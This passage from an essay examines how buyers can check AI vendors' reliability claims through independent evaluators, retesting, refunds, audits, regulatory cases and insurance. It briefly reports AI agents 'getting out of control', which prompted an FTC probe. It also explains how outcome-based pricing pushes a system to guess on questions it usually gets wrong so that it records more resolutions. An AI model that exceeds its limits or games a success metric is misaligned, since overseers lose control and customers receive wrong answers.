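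In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the new access began, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any power METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it, but it chose its own evaluator.

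However, METR has disagreed with Anthropic. An earlier report put the risk from automated research at very low, and METR (2026) reviewed it and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion. An auditor that only wanted to please its client would be unlikely to publish such a finding.

The Gujarat experiment suggests letting a public body assign evaluators to companies and having a second team repeat some of their work. Assigning a new evaluator every year might be a mistake, because evaluators need a long time to understand how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. An evaluator that works with several companies might also depend less on any one of them. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report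 (February to March 2026)*. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, according to a progress report by METR (2025).

The travel insurer would learn almost nothing from any of these reviews about how well a model would handle its claims, because a model that poses no risk of catastrophe can still misread a baggage receipt.

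### When the system changes after the test

An AI vendor can replace its model overnight, much faster than a factory changes. Suppose a vendor does so every three months, and each new model has a 10% chance of pushing the error rate above the insurer's limit of 3.75%. If nobody tests the system between yearly certificates, there is a 27% chance that it will be over the limit after three changes. With a test after each change, the insurer could learn of most such failures within days.

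Repeated tests can be inexpensive. A certifier that reruns its 600 graded claims and replaces a quarter of them each time would pay $6,000 per round for the new ones. The quarterly tests in AIUC-1 suit this approach better than a yearly audit under ISO/IEC 42001, though a good audit would examine how the vendor tests its own updates.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. Certificates from notified bodies can last four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products, even though the most popular models change within a year.

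But cancelling the certificate after every change could also do harm, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault might delay fixing it to keep the certificate. It would be better to let the vendor install the fix at once, tell its customers and retest within a few weeks.

The buyer can also change how it uses the system. If a certifier tests a system with a clerk reviewing its output and the insurer later drops the review, more errors get through even though the vendor has changed nothing, and the certifier may never find out. A useful certificate would therefore state which insurance claims it covers and how much human checking it assumes, and the insurer would have to keep meeting those conditions.

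### What it costs a small vendor

As with a published test, most of the cost of a certificate does not depend on the vendor's size. If the tests, audits and paperwork cost $60,000 a year, a vendor that handles a million claims a year pays six cents a claim, but one that handles 16,000 pays $3.75. If the small vendor's system is worth $6 a claim to an insurer and costs $3.70 to run, a certificate would turn the vendor's profit into a loss. Insurers that insist on certificates would then lose a good vendor, and those that take a missing certificate as a sign of poor quality would misjudge it. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to consider small vendors' size when setting fees, but this doesn't make the tests themselves cheaper.

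A central pool could help here too. If ten vendors handle four million claims a year between them and their certificates cost $600,000 in total, a levy of 15 cents a claim would cover them. The small vendor would pay $2,400. The vendor with a million claims would pay $150,000, which is $90,000 more than its own certificate costs, so it would have good reason to oppose the plan.

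## Do penalties, liability and warranties make promises believable?

A vendor that understates its error rate often loses nothing when the truth comes out. Buyers would have more reason to believe vendors that had to pay for being wrong, whether through a refund, a fine or a lawsuit. Any of these would make a vendor's promise more informative, because the promise would cost the vendor more if it were false than if it were true.

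### A refund that only a good vendor can afford

Suppose two vendors each offer the travel insurer a system for $4 a claim. Each system costs 50 cents a claim to run, and both vendors say theirs makes errors on 2% of claims. One is telling the truth, but the other's system actually makes errors on 6%. The insurer asks both for a $100 refund on every error. Assume for now that every error is discovered within the year.

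| Per claim | 2% errors | 6% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Running cost | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Refunds | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Vendor's profit | $1.50 | −$2.50 |
| Insurer's total cost, after refunds | $6.00 | $10.00 |

Only the honest vendor can afford to agree, so the insurer learns which system is better without testing either. Sanford Grossman's 1981 article on disclosure also describes warranties as a way for sellers to reveal quality.

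At this price, the refund separates the better vendor from the worse one only if it is between about $58 and $175 per error. Below that range the worse vendor still makes money, and above it even the better one loses money. A vendor that returns only its $4 fee for each error tells the insurer very little, because this costs even the worse vendor just 24 cents a claim on average.

A refund also gives the vendor a reason to pass difficult claims to a clerk. Suppose the system can estimate its chance of error on each claim, and the vendor earns nothing on claims it passes on. The vendor has already spent the 50 cents when it decides, so it earns more by settling a claim than by passing it on if the expected refund is less than $4, which means a chance of error below 4%. The insurer wants the same limit, because above 4% a clerk at $8 is cheaper. Without the refund, the vendor would earn most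 by settling every claim.

If the refund were $1,000, the vendor would settle only claims with a chance of error below 0.4%, and clerks would handle many claims that the system could have handled more cheaply. Critics of strict liability worry about this kind of over-caution.

A vendor that does not know its own error rate might offer the refund and lose money. But the insurer would at least get $100 for each error, and the vendor would have a good reason to test its system before signing.

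### Errors that nobody traces

The insurer can claim refunds only for errors it finds. If it finds fewer than 58% of them, the vendor with the 6% error rate can promise $100 per error and still make a profit.

A larger refund could make up for the errors the insurer misses. If the insurer finds one error in ten, a $1,000 refund for each error found costs each vendor as much, on average, as a $100 refund for every error. But this works only if the errors the insurer finds resemble the ones it misses. In claims handling they don't, because complaints reveal only wrongful refusals. A refund that depends on complaints would therefore encourage the vendor to approve doubtful claims, which would reduce its refund bill while the insurer lost money on payments it never hears about.

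The insurer could instead tie the vendor's pay to a random audit. It would pay 50 cents a claim upfront to cover the running cost and hold back the other $3.50, or $350,000 on 100,000 claims. At the end of the year, outside assessors would re-decide 600 randomly chosen claims, and the vendor would forfeit the $350,000 if the system got more than 20 of them wrong. A vendor with a 2% error rate would forfeit it about 1% of the time. A vendor with a 6% error rate would forfeit it more than 99% of the time, so it would have almost nothing to gain from the contract.

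The audit costs $24,000 and finds wrongful payments as easily as wrongful refusals. Holding the money back also protects the insurer from a vendor that promises refunds, pays its profits to its owners and goes bankrupt, but an honest start-up may be unable to wait a year for most of its revenue. Under the sharp limit, a vendor with a 3.5% error rate would forfeit all the withheld money about half the time, even though its system is slightly better than a clerk. A payment that falls gradually with the number of errors would be fairer.

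Small buyers again get less help. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year would pay only $8,000 in fees, so it could not justify a $24,000 audit unless it shared the audit with others.

### What regulators have done about false claims

Like a refund, a fine for false advertising takes money from a vendor whose claim is false, but the money goes to the government. Suppose a vendor earns $350,000 by advertising a false error rate, and regulators catch one such vendor in ten. The fine then has to exceed $3.5 million to make lying unprofitable. American authorities have acted against several AI vendors, but in the cases below the vendors paid far less than that or nothing.

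Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements generated by AI) and below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones. To confirm either claim at 95% confidence, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no such errors. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours.

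In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate", which leaves open how far off they were. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how much to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm note by Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024). Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

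Workado sold an AI-text detector that it advertised as more than 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a complaint against the company in April 2025. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says that the tool correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. The tool's developers had tuned the model for academic writing, but Workado's users mostly wanted to check marketing material.

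Buyers could easily have found this out by asking a chatbot for ten advertisements and running them through the detector. It would have had about a 2% chance of getting nine or more right, compared with 98% if the advertised accuracy were true. A false claim can persist even when a simple test would expose it, perhaps because each customer assumes that somebody else has checked.

The FTC's final order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers. Workado did not have to pay a fine, but each later violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's announcement. The threat of that penalty makes Workado's next claim more believable, but it does little for the claims of vendors the FTC has not yet caught.

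A vendor can mislead through its choice of definition. Presto Automation sold a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and it told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that Presto counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order in the original version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to test in June 2023.

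Some of Presto's managers saw the problem, and one warned colleagues in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company explained the human role in public filings later that year, after learning of the SEC's investigation. It also disclosed that its average rate, even by its own definition, was 85%. The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but, taking its weak finances into account, did not fine it. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

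The 95% figure misled restaurants in a different way. They may have cared mainly about freeing their own staff, which the system did to some extent. But a chain that thought it was buying software that would get cheaper and better every year was actually buying the work of a call centre.

Buyers can make some use of what listed vendors tell their shareholders, because shareholders can sue over false statements. Fortune (2026) cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most alleging that companies had overstated what their AI could do.

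Some sellers lie about what the product is. Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to find potential customers from conversations picked up by their phones and televisions. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data, and Cox was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup. Cox coached its staff to reassure doubtful buyers with more false details.

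In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox and two marketing firms to pay $930,000 in total. The Desk (2026) reports that Cox will pay $880,000 of this and that the money should help customers recover some of what they spent. But if a seller that gets caught only has to return the money, it will still profit from lying on average.

### How American enforcement has changed

The FTC has kept pursuing false claims about AI under the Trump administration. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the most recent involve claims made to other businesses. The FTC has also charged companies that supply deceptive marketing material for others to use, so a vendor may be liable for a deceptive brochure it gives a reseller.

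But the Commission has become less willing to act against a product because of how people might misuse it. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. According to the FTC's statement on Rytr, the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy describes this as the FTC's first action under the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed it to review its earlier orders. The Commission's decision, quoted by Wiggin and Dana, distinguished Rytr from companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

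Two later FTC steps have less to do with reliability. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in a proposed policy from July 2026, the FTC warned companies that altering a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could deceive consumers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September the agency opened an industry-wide investigation into AI's dangers to consumers, following incidents in which AI agents got out of control.

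An insurer should therefore ask for a specific error rate in writing, along with the test behind it. Regulators can disprove "2% on lost-bag claims" more easily than "highly accurate". The insurer can also put the figure in the contract and sue if the actual rate is higher, without waiting for a regulator.

### Who pays when a system makes a mistake

A customer harmed by an AI system's mistake usually turns first to the company that used the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

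Whether the company can recover such losses from its vendor depends mostly on their contract. Standard terms for AI services commonly provide the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking the output. They exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and often cap the vendor's total liability at the fees for the past 12 months. Many vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover a wrongly settled insurance claim.

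Suppose the insurer pays 50 cents a claim, or $50,000 a year. Errors do $1.2 million of harm at a 6% error rate and $400,000 at a 2% rate. Even if the vendor accepted liability for every error up to the $50,000 cap, it would owe the full $50,000 in both cases. A vendor with a bad system could accept these terms as easily as one with a good system, so the insurer learns nothing about quality from them.

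The cap may be fair. A vendor that charges 50 cents a claim cannot cover $200 errors at that price, and it has little control over which claims the insurer gives the system or whether anyone checks the results. To cover every error in full, it would need to charge about $4 more a claim even at a 2% error rate. Large buyers can negotiate a higher cap for a higher price, while small buyers usually have to accept the standard terms.

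Legislators could also impose liability that contracts cannot remove. Liability was the most effective single safeguard in the 2011 laboratory experiment. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, it makes reliable systems more profitable even if buyers understand nothing.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer remains liable for defects introduced by its later updates.

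But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work at all. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could claim against its maker, but the hospital could not claim for lost revenue. The travel insurer could not recover wrongful payments, and a customer whose lost-bag claim the system wrongly refused could not use the directive to get the money. A business that substantially modifies a system and then puts it into service can even become liable as its manufacturer.

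The Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Business buyers in Europe therefore still depend mainly on their contracts and national law.

Strict liability can drive useful products off the market. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits led American makers of whooping cough vaccine to withdraw until only one remained. Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that compensates injured people from a tax on vaccines. AI vendors could react similarly by refusing to serve hospitals or by passing almost every case to a person. AI would then make fewer errors only because people were doing the work again, at a higher cost and with errors of their own.

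### Paying for results

Some vendors charge only when their system succeeds. Fin's vendor charges $0.99 per outcome, so it earns nothing from a customer the system fails to help. This resembles a warranty, but losing 99 cents is a small penalty if the wrong answer costs the buyer $200. Somebody also has to decide whether the system succeeded.

Suppose a customer asks a question that the system has a 40% chance of answering correctly. If the system passes the question to a person, the vendor earns nothing. If it guesses, and half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave without asking for more help, it records a resolution 70% of the time. The vendor then earns an average of 69 cents from a guess that is usually wrong. Even an honest vendor's engineers will gradually teach the system to guess if they adjust it to raise the number of resolutions.

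The buyer could define success more strictly, for example by requiring that the customer not return with the same problem for 30 days. This would catch some wrong answers but miss those that customers believe. Letting the buyer decide which answers count as successes creates the opposite problem, because the buyer could save money by calling good answers bad. The buyer and seller could agree on a definition beforehand and let an outsider grade a random sample, as in the audit described above.

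They should also define who does the work. Under Presto's definition, a vendor could bill for an "automated" order that a worker abroad had typed in. The buyer might accept this, but it should know about it, especially if those workers receive its customers' private data.

Free trials and exit rights can also be evidence that a vendor expects its product to satisfy customers. Suppose a vendor spends $100,000 setting up the insurer's system and then earns $3.50 a claim, or about $29,000 a month. It needs more than three months to recover the set-up cost, so it loses money if the insurer leaves after two. A vendor that expects its customers to be disappointed quickly would not offer them the right to leave that early.

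But the insurer has to discover the errors before its right to leave expires. In a 14-day trial it would process about 3,800 claims, more than enough for a sample of 600. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year would process only 77, fewer than the 80 needed for the quickest test of whether the system beats a clerk. It would take about a month to collect the 160 claims needed to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 6% one. For either insurer, lawsuits over refused claims may take years to arrive. The right to leave is also worth less if the insurer has already dismissed its clerks.

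### Can an insurance company do the testing?

The travel insurer could buy insurance against its system's errors. The underwriter selling this cover has to know the error rate to set a price. If each error costs $200, covering them all costs the underwriter $4 a claim at a 2% error rate and $12 at 6%. Suppose two vendors both report a 2% error rate, but the underwriter quotes $5 a claim to cover one system and $14 to cover the other. If the underwriter has tested both systems, the travel insurer then has a good idea of which vendor to believe.

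Insurers are well placed to test AI systems because they can spread the cost over many customers and lose money if they misjudge a system's reliability. American insurers had similar reasons to support Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment for fire risk in the 1890s. For AI, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered performance insurance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did in an initial test.

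Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. A firm could therefore discover only after a lawsuit that its ordinary policy doesn't cover a chatbot's mistakes.

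These exclusions do not prove that AI systems are unreliable, because insurers also dislike losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay $1 million and has only about a one-in-2,000 chance of paying more than $5 million. If all 100 firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected payment is the same, but there is a 1% chance of paying $100 million, which a small insurer could not survive.

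In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated how insurance might affect the use of AI. Their market had 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer. A language model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions over 300 simulated days. The losses came from a real AI agent doing office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in a closed test environment. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

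| Average at the end of 300 days | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |

The gap in adoption was much larger earlier on, averaging 26 to 30 percentage points over each run, so insurance mainly led firms to adopt AI sooner. By the end, 97% of the firms that used AI had cover. The insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims.

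These results show at most that insurance could reduce excessive caution. A small language model may not decide as managers would, and three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. More importantly, Yuan and colleagues held adverse selection and moral hazard constant, so the simulation leaves out how insurance attracts firms with bad systems and how firms take less care when an insurer pays for their losses. Higher adoption also does not mean better decisions, since some of the additional firms might have been right to wait.

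Moral hazard could easily lead to over-deployment at the travel insurer. If a policy paid more than three-quarters of every loss, the insurer would bear less than $50 of each $200 error, too little to justify a clerk's review even at a 6% error rate. The underwriter would have to make the review a condition of the policy and check from time to time that the clerks were doing it.
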